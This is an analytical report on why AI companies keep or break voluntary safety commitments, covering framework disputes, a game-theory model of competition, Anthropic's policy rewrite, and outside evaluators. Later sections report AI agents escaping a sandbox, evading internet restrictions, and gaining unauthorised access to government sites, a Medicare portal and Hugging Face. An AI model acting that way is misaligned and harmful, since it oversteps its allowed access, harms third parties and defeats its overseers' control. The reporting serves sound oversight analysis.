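These dates make the Accord much more precise. In January anyone will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and expect a yes or a no. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". It is unclear whether a four-month research pilot like Apollo's counts as hiring an auditor. A company could also meet the January deadline with very undemanding standards, because the statement sets a date for the standards but lets the companies decide their content. The News International overstates the text by calling the deadlines firm, since companies "will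 aim to" have a committee meet. Only a committee of the company's own board has the task of reviewing compliance.

### Three disputes over performance

The Accord is too new to have produced a proper dispute over a breach, but the older commitments have produced several. In three of these, the parties mostly agreed on what the company had done but disagreed about what the wording required. Much of the evidence on the two disputes from 2026 comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for The Midas Project, which itself put questions to Google, so this is a critic's account, though it quotes the companies' documents and replies.

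OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026 and classed it as "High" in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards before a model with a High rating is released. Critics read this as including safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself acts against its developers' intentions, as well as against misuse by customers. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI wrote that it was "activating associated safeguards". On page 29, it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

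In its defence, OpenAI said that the framework was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant the misalignment safeguards to apply only to a model that also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone on extended tasks. The critics Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the wording and found no ambiguity.

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage unprompted. But the company also said it had no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy, so its reading makes the safeguards depend on a finding that its tests cannot reliably produce. A cautious company would apply the safeguards until it could show that they were unnecessary. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed the problem in its own report, and critics would have had much less evidence without that disclosure.

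**Gemini 3 Deep Think.** Google's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the company said that it had also run extra safety evaluations and that these showed the model was safe to release.

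The following week Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card, a document that describes a model and its tests. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that for seven days users had a frontier model while the published evaluations covered only its predecessor. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

Which model lay underneath matters less than both sides suggest, because a rise in performance triggers the clause, and a gain of 53 points looks material whatever produced it. In Google's favour, part of the gain may come from using more computing power on each answer, and a reasoning score doesn't measure danger. Google's second argument is stronger than its first. The quoted clause promises evaluations but doesn't promise to publish them, so Google may have complied if it ran more tests, though outsiders cannot confirm that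 it ran them.

The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about the wording of the shared commitments. In the Seoul commitments, companies promise to assess risks before "deploying" a model and to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the commitments. Google had also promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models. Neither text has a publication deadline tied to a model's release, and the Seoul drafters defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not deployment.

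Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental" and published a short model card about three weeks later. Before the card appeared, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had not issued one because it considered the release experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports. Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks.

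The parliamentarians have the stronger argument about the commitment's purpose. A safety report exists partly so that outsiders can judge a model before many people depend on it, and the label on a release does not change who can use it. But Google has a reasonable defence based on the commitment's wording, because a report published three weeks after release is late only if it was due on the day of release. The parliamentarians seem to have understood this, since their letter asked mainly for a definition and a date.

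Bargaining over signatures explains the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute fairly well, but it explains the other two only indirectly, because OpenAI and Google each wrote their own framework and had no other signatory to satisfy. The negotiators at Seoul avoided agreeing on thresholds by leaving them to each company, which moved the ambiguity into documents that each company both writes and interprets. A company may write loosely to keep its options open or because it did not foresee a case, and readers can rarely tell which from the wording alone.

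Even a commitment with a precise numerical threshold can leave room for dispute about which models it covers. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

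### The case for loose wording

The Seoul signatories justified flexibility in the text by citing "the evolving state of the science". This is a good reason, since any test fixed in May 2024 could soon have been obsolete. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball makes a similar case about California's Senate Bill 53. Ball says the bill's lack of prescription is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists should lead.

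The Accord's first months also give some support to starting with loose wording. Zuckerberg described it as a start, and it gained dates nine weeks after the signing. A stricter draft might have drawn fewer signatures and led to no December meeting.

This defence covers only some of what the drafters left open. Scientists may not know which test best predicts whether a model can help build a weapon, but a company can still promise to publish its results by the day the public gets access, or agree in advance on who will decide whether a rule applies. A commitment could leave the tests and thresholds to each company and still specify when the company reports, what evidence it must produce, and who settles a disagreement. Under such a commitment, OpenAI would have submitted its reading of "High" to that arbiter before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, and there would have been little to argue about in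 the Gemini 2.5 Pro case. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend more precise commitments.

Fast progress can also be a reason for firmer rules. David Robinson, who recently left a senior role on OpenAI's safety team, argued to the Associated Press that the Accord is no substitute for hard law, saying that the time between model generations "is measured in weeks". An arbiter would also have to work quickly, because a ruling that takes months may come after the company has replaced the model.

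Accounting has roughly this arrangement, which Gallagher proposes as a model. In the United States an expert non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the standards, and a federal regulator oversees it. Auditors check companies' books against rules the companies did not write, and the board can revise the rules without new legislation. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a version for AI in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and licensed private bodies, none of which exist yet, would compete to develop the methods.

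However, companies that would sign a loosely worded commitment may refuse one that appoints an arbiter. The foreign investment committee can insist on enforceable terms because it has legal authority over deals that companies want to complete. The hosts at Seoul and the White House had no comparable leverage over the companies they invited.

Clearer wording would also leave some failures untouched. The Seoul text specified a document and a deadline, and several signatories still published nothing.

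## Competition: when keeping a commitment costs more than breaking it

A company may understand exactly what it promised and still break the promise, because keeping it would mean losing business to a rival. In the condition for compliance, C ≤ p × F + R, competition raises C, the cost of keeping the commitment. A developer that holds back a finished model for three months loses three months of sales, and some of the customers and researchers who leave in that time won't come back. How much it loses depends on whether its rivals hold back too, which the condition leaves out because it treats each company separately. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, accounts for rivals' choices.

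### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose companies A and B have agreed to hold back any model that fails a safety test, and each now decides whether to keep the agreement. The table gives their payoffs, A's first, in units that combine money, market position and safety.

| | B keeps the agreement | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A breaks it | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B keeps the agreement, company A gets a payoff of 3 by keeping it too and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the agreement whatever B does, and B is in the same position. So both break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless. Trust doesn't help, because A gains 2 by breaking the agreement if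 it is sure B will keep it, but only 1 if it is sure B will break it.

The payoffs have standard letters. T, the temptation, is what a company gets by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it (5). R, the reward, is what each gets when both keep it (3). P, the punishment, is what each gets when both break it (1), and S is what a company gets if it alone keeps the agreement (0). The R here is unrelated to the R in the condition for compliance.

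Companies deal with each other repeatedly, which can change the result. Suppose each company keeps the agreement until the other breaks it, and after that never keeps it again. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives to the next round compared with the current one. A company that always complies gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − w) in total. A company that breaks the agreement gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + wP/(1 − w). Complying is at least as good when

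w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the payoffs in the table this is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5, so cooperation can hold if each company cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. If the gain from one breach is much larger, and T is 20, the figure rises to 17/19, or about 0.89. (With a prize that size, two companies would do even better by taking turns to break the agreement, but rivals can't take turns at winning a market for good.)

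The weight w reflects both patience and the chance of a comparable next round. If a company discounts next year by 5% and sees a 90% chance that the rivalry will continue on similar terms, its w is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. That is well above what is needed when T is 5 and slightly below what is needed when T is 20.

Several features of AI development make the condition harder to meet. Rapid progress lowers w, because a company that expects the next generation of models to change who leads the market has less reason to fear how its rivals will respond later. The prospect of a decisive lead raises T. Slow detection raises the minimum w. If the others need two rounds to notice a breach and respond, the offender collects T twice, and w has to be at least 0.71 instead of 0.5. One impatient company can end the agreement for everybody, so larger agreements are more fragile. If each company independently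 has a 90% chance of being patient enough, the chance that all of them are patient enough is 81% for two companies, 53% for the six that signed the White House Accord, and 12% for the twenty that signed at Seoul.

Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee cooperation either. A company that expects its rivals to break the agreement still does best by breaking it too.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

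Anthropic has explained its reasoning about competitors in more detail than most companies. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, was the first safety framework. The company defined levels of dangerous capability, listed the safeguards each level would require, and promised to pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready. In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

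Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company declines to follow the industry-wide list unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this has not yet happened but seems likely enough to prepare for.

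Anthropic's argument against pausing alone follows the reasoning of the prisoner's dilemma, except that Anthropic says a lone pause would be bad for the world as well as for itself. The argument may be right, but any company that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use it, and most companies probably see themselves that way. It is also hard to test, because nobody has seen a leading developer stop for a long time while the rest continued.

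The change mostly affects future safeguards. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, including filters that block help with biological weapons. It moved the next level of security, designed to stop state-backed hackers from stealing model weights, to the list of industry-wide recommendations. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it calls non-binding, and a report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some it uses only internally.

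Anthropic (2026) blamed inconclusive tests and a political climate hostile to regulation, as well as competition. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high, and a longer laboratory trial was inconclusive too. The company also cited a report from the research institute RAND, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" for any company. A monopolist would have had the same trouble with the tests and security, although it would have been freer to wait.

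Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has said that the old policy also put him under enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the capabilities that defined its higher thresholds, or that the safeguards would be good enough. Had the company declared that a model had crossed one of those thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow its own development, which would have harmed it greatly and, he thought, brought little public benefit. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements as a result. Even so, this pressure is a serious weakness in any framework where the company that a finding would harm is also the one that makes it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, treats it as one of the two main justifications for the change.

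On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, set at the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged that this was becoming harder to say with confidence, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, so this is where it would have felt the pressure. Version 3.0, two weeks later, replaced the threshold with a much higher one. The timing looks bad, but staff had been discussing a similar policy since January 2025, according to Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

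Karnofsky doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would see a rival's pause purely as an opportunity, and he doesn't regard the race as a coordination problem. One way to model this is to assume that these companies don't prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so their R is no higher than their P. The fraction (T − R)/(T − P) is then at least 1, and no realistic amount of patience makes the agreement hold. If he is right, better-designed promises between companies won't be enough, and someone outside the industry would have to change the payoffs.

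### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Nobody disputes that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. The argument is about how much that right excuses.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz collects evidence that this excuses little. When a critic complained that the 2023 policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic could not have read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that staff used the commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to binding ones. Thomas partly agrees. He thinks the company's text and many employees' statements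 in 2023 and 2024 suggested something much more ironclad than version 3.0, and that this showed poor judgement.

Anthropic's defenders reply that the pledge was never unconditional. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless competitor. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, denies that it has made a U-turn. Hubinger says he claimed only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines could never move.

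Anthropic did not use the escape clause, which weakens it as a defence. The clause applied when a competitor had created a serious risk and Anthropic's own contribution would be small, and it required the company to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act. By Anthropic's own account, those conditions had not been met in February 2026. The company relied instead on its general right to rewrite the document. When a company keeps that right, only the embarrassment of changing a promise holds it to the promise. Karnofsky had complained that people treated the policy as a hard commitment, and Mowshowitz countered that their anger at a broken commitment was what enforced it.

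The Seoul commitments give a firmer standard, since Anthropic signed them. Anthropic met the condition for revising a framework by publishing its reasons thoroughly. But signatories also promised to hold back a model whose risk stays above the threshold, with no exception for when competitors are careless. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to delay only in certain competitive situations and to publish its reasoning in the others. On a plain reading, the new policy falls short of the Seoul text, though no one has shown that Anthropic released a model the old policy would have stopped.

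Commentators disagree less about the decision itself. Williams and Freund describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused, kept it and invoked the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last, partly because the escape clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that its additional risk was small. Their first reaction was negative, though, and they still worry that other companies will copy the retreat without adopting the new reports. Habryka, one of the harshest critics, also thinks the old policy was unworkable and that abandoning it was right. But he and Mowshowitz want Anthropic to lose trust as a result. If a company can escape a burdensome promise by revising it and still keep its reputation, every other signatory learns that it can do the same.

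### Clauses that depend on competitors

The competitor clauses in the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) cover three situations. The first column of the table below uses the policy's headings.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| "Anthropic in the lead": it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
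| "Competitors have strong safety measures": strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| "General upleveling": a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here refers narrowly to AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The table doesn't cover the most important case in the prisoner's dilemma, in which Anthropic is level with a competitor whose safeguards are weak. In wording added after version 3.0, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in that case, but it does not promise to. Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

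Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if others were careless. Now it begins with weaker ones and strengthens them if others are careful, or if it has a clear lead. This leads to a different result when every company adopts the same rule. Two companies that each comply until the other stops will both comply from the start, but if each waits for the other to comply first, neither ever will, even if both would have been willing to.

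Other developers had written similar clauses before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 made its adoption of the measures depend on whether similar organisations adopted them, a broader exception with fewer conditions. Meta took a less direct approach that month by reserving its most serious category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so a capability that people could already get from a competitor's model might not count. Google DeepMind and Meta have since issued new versions.

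OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of these on paper, because they require a public announcement and require the company to keep its protections stronger than its competitor's. But they still allow protections to weaken gradually across companies. If the least careful company is at 2 on some scale of protection, a company that normally requires 8 may drop to 3, and a third company may then use that 3 to justify its own reduction. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully would limit this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that requirement.

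### Costly restraint in 2026

If competition made restraint impossible, leading companies would never stop work voluntarily. In 2026 they did so several times.

OpenAI slowed its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said put it at a serious competitive disadvantage. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* reports that a series of security incidents preceded the halt. In one, an agent in a training task got round its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and users' images leaked. In others, agents gained unauthorised access to government websites. Also in September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal,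 reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

At the end of August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic announced that it had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 30 November it moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and described the six-week postponement as proactive and not prompted by any incident.

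The signed commitments probably deserve little credit for this. The Accord dates from 29 September, after OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's suspension, and none of its controls and audits requires a company to stop training. The Seoul commitments do require a halt in some circumstances, but according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI cites its September pause as a safety decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This suggests that OpenAI acted on its own judgement. The commitments may still have helped indirectly, by giving safety staff procedures and authority that they used when the incidents occurred, but outsiders cannot easily tell.

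Incidents better explain most of the pauses, and they fit the condition for compliance. Before an incident, a company weighs a certain delay against a harm that may never happen. Afterwards, its agents have entered somebody else's systems, customers and officials are watching, and carrying on could hurt the company more than stopping. Carrying on could also expose it to liability. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that existing law holds AI companies responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. A company that let a known fault cause a second breach would struggle to show that it had taken such care. This is an inference from the companies' position, and neither has said that fear of lawsuits led it to pause.

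Anthropic's November delay fits this pattern less easily, if Amodei is right that no incident caused it. The company accepted a cost that no signed commitment required, eleven days after its shares began trading. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that the shares then rose by roughly 7% at the opening, which is close to $90 billion on a value of around $1.3 trillion. The rise suggests that investors did not regard a short pause as a serious loss, and perhaps that C is smaller than companies claim. But rumours all weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could have moved the price by themselves.

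The delay also lasted only six weeks, and Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, had recently paused too, though it was unclear in early December whether that pause had ended. Karnofsky thought that meeting the old policy's highest security requirements might have meant pausing for years. A six-week delay is little evidence of whether a company would do that while its competitors kept working. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, but this delay probably doesn't meet that condition.

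The waiting periods in the announcement give a rough idea of how much competition still matters. Amodei wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a voluntary wait of 14 days. The company is prepared to wait four to six times as long if everybody else must wait too. Some of the difference may be ordinary caution about a new procedure, but a prisoner's dilemma would produce a gap in the same direction. Amodei and OpenAI's leaders have both called for common rules, which raises the question of why willing companies don't simply agree on them.

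### Competition that raises standards

Rivalry can also push companies towards more safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

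Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, since it justifies building the technology he warns about, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but notes that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to name the practice it wants to hear about. Competition could still strengthen some promises while weakening others. Recruits can see a published framework or a risk report, and a competitor can match it without falling behind, whereas matching a long pause would mean giving up the position the companies are competing for. This would explain why frameworks spread and became more detailed while their pledges to stop weakened.

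Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, it met one of its non-binding goals in October, almost three months early. The goal was to develop an automated method for finding ways around its safeguards that performed at least as well as the outsiders it pays to look for them. This required research effort but no product delay, so it is a small example of a commitment that a company could keep while racing its competitors.

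A promise is harder to keep when keeping it exposes trade secrets. By December, Mowshowitz had concluded that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had not fully kept its promise to give outside evaluators employee-level access, because even a well-intentioned company has intellectual property to protect.

### Failures that competition explains poorly

By the end of 2025, six Seoul signatories had still not published a safety framework, while all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, who include the fiercest competitors in the industry, had published theirs. Publishing a framework delays no product, and the six could have copied the structure of a dozen examples. This record is almost the reverse of what competition should produce, because competition should most weaken burdensome commitments and those made by the companies competing hardest.

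Competition is a strained explanation for a company's failure to publish a safety framework. A smaller developer has fewer people to spare, so writing one takes up a larger share of its staff's time. Thresholds may also be harder to follow than to write, and a company that expects to ignore them might prefer not to have any. But the Seoul text let companies set their own thresholds, and IBM published only a summary of its existing practices without suffering any evident harm. A company worried about future burdens could have published something equally thin.

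The White House commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws raises the same difficulty. Half the signatories earned no points for it, though such a programme costs little compared with training a frontier model and gives nothing useful to a competitor. The cost of keeping promises like these is too small to explain much of the failure. The more likely causes are a low chance that anyone will check and little to lose if someone does.

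## Verification: when nobody outside can check

A company that skips a promised test saves the same amount of time whether or not anyone finds out. Suppose it places no value on keeping its word, gains 10 by breaking a commitment, and faces a penalty of 50 if caught. By the condition for compliance, it gains from a breach whenever p, the chance of detection, is below 20%. At 10%, the penalty averages 5, so the company comes out 5 ahead on average. A company that values its word at 4 would need less monitoring, because it would comply at any p of 12% or more.

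The longer evidence of a breach lasts, the more likely outsiders are to discover the breach. If they have a 10% chance each quarter of discovering an old breach, the chance that they have found it reaches 19% after two quarters and 27% after three, which is enough to make the breach too risky. Anyone can notice a missing document for as long as it stays missing, but a skipped test may leave no trace unless an employee talks.

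Weak checking also hurts honest companies, because a company that keeps its promise in private looks the same as one that doesn't. Suppose a rival will hold back its own model only if it is at least 80% sure that the other company is holding back too. It starts out 60% sure, so without an inspection it releases its model. If an inspector who catches three-quarters of breaches and never accuses an honest company finds nothing, the rival's confidence rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 86%, and it holds back. If the inspector catches only half of breaches, a clean inspection raises confidence to just 75%, and the rival still releases its model.

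That second inspector would easily deter a breach in the earlier example, where 20% was enough. So a check can be strong enough to keep a company honest but too weak to convince others that it is honest, unless they know what the company stood to gain and lose. Such mistrust can make an agreement fail even when every company is willing to keep it.

### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can observe much more about some commitments than others. The table lists what an outsider can observe alongside the average scores Wang and colleagues gave for the White House commitments.

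| Promise | What an outsider can observe | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | The mark, with a tool that reads it | 84% among companies that make such models |
| Publish reports or a safety framework | The document and its date | 64% for public reports |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | The programme's terms | 34% |
| Share information on risks | Membership of a forum, but rarely what members tell each other | 53% |
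| Test models before release | Whatever results the company publishes | 35% |
| Protect model weights | Almost nothing, short of a theft | 17% |
| Control internal use, or halt training | Almost nothing | Not scored |

Companies generally scored lower on commitments that are harder for outsiders to see, with two exceptions. They scored badly on rewards for outsiders, even though these are public. They scored fairly well on information sharing, which is mostly hidden, but consortium membership alone guaranteed every company 25% there.

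The scores count only public documentation, so this pattern does not prove that companies cheat where nobody can see them. If companies did 60% of what they promised on every commitment, and 90% of their visible work but only 30% of their hidden work left public evidence, they would score 54% on the visible promises and 18% on the hidden ones. Wang and colleagues add that a company sometimes lacks the authority to disclose what it has shared with a government or another company. Only somebody with access can tell whether a company that has published no evidence did the work.

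### Government testing before release

Most of the developers that promised at Bletchley to give the UK's AI Safety Institute early access to their models had reportedly not done so by April 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that month that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea, but very difficult to implement". *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit* (Haven, 2024) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through by June. OpenAI had shared models after launch, but it was unclear whether it had shared any beforehand.

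His company did implement it that June, when the UK institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. By the end of the year the two institutes had published joint reports on their pre-release tests of one model from each company. The early record therefore shows delay more than outright refusal, at least for these developers.

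Both institutes changed their names in 2025, the British one to the AI Security Institute and the American one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their access has depended on voluntary agreements with companies, and none of the four layers of control in the White House Accord gives a government institute a role. In 2026 most of the argument about outside access shifted to private evaluators.

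An evaluator with full access to a model before release can confirm how the model behaved in the tests that were run. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make such results informative beyond the specific settings tested. An evaluator who receives a finished model also learns little about how the developer's staff used it in the months before.

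### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman promised in September 2026 are meant to observe what happens in those months. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators who watch models during training, follow decisions about those models, speak directly to employees and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. This access would cover most of the lower rows of the table above.

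Anthropic acted sooner and gave more access. On 15 October it announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Its other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval before it publishes.

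OpenAI's terms of access vary by assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its terms in unusual detail and states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and records of interventions | A handful of models, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents |
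| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds as infeasible to share, a security risk or intellectual property | Any further access that OpenAI declines to approve |
| Publication | Redactions, which METR may publicly question | May explain the conditions and limits of its work | Redactions, and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

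The last restriction on Transluce matters most for signed commitments. If its staff found a serious problem in an unreleased model, the board's Safety and Security Committee would receive the full findings, but the public would not. Transluce will, however, publicly report what access it requested and what OpenAI declined, and other agreements could easily include the same clause.

Access to people is even more limited. NPR reported that if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems. OpenAI answered that assessors may ask to speak to people outside the list, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects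 the relationships to deepen. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote where OpenAI concedes that METR's assignment is narrower than METR had proposed.

Staff may also hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Either way, the firings could make colleagues more cautious, and Balesni wrote that some were already afraid to speak.

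Even when evaluators get access, they may receive more material than they can reliably review. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit then investigated on site for six days in total. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

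Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, though it acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and approves the staff Transluce sends. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, and a company that chooses its evaluators can favour lenient ones, although payment doesn't prove bias.

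METR's work at Anthropic before the embedding began is the best evidence so far that access can change a conclusion. Over 11 weeks between August and October, a small team examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

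METR and Anthropic disagree about whether the company has reached a threshold in its own framework, and the Seoul commitments depend on that judgement. A reader of Anthropic's public report could have been suspicious, but METR had the private version and extensive unpublished data. The disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic broke a promise, since the evidence was uncertain and METR claims only that its view is plausible.

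### Waiting for a company to report itself

When no evaluator is present, outsiders usually learn of a failure from the company. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI reported this to the Australian government in September. ITPro places OpenAI's disclosure among a wave of admissions that followed the news about Hugging Face.

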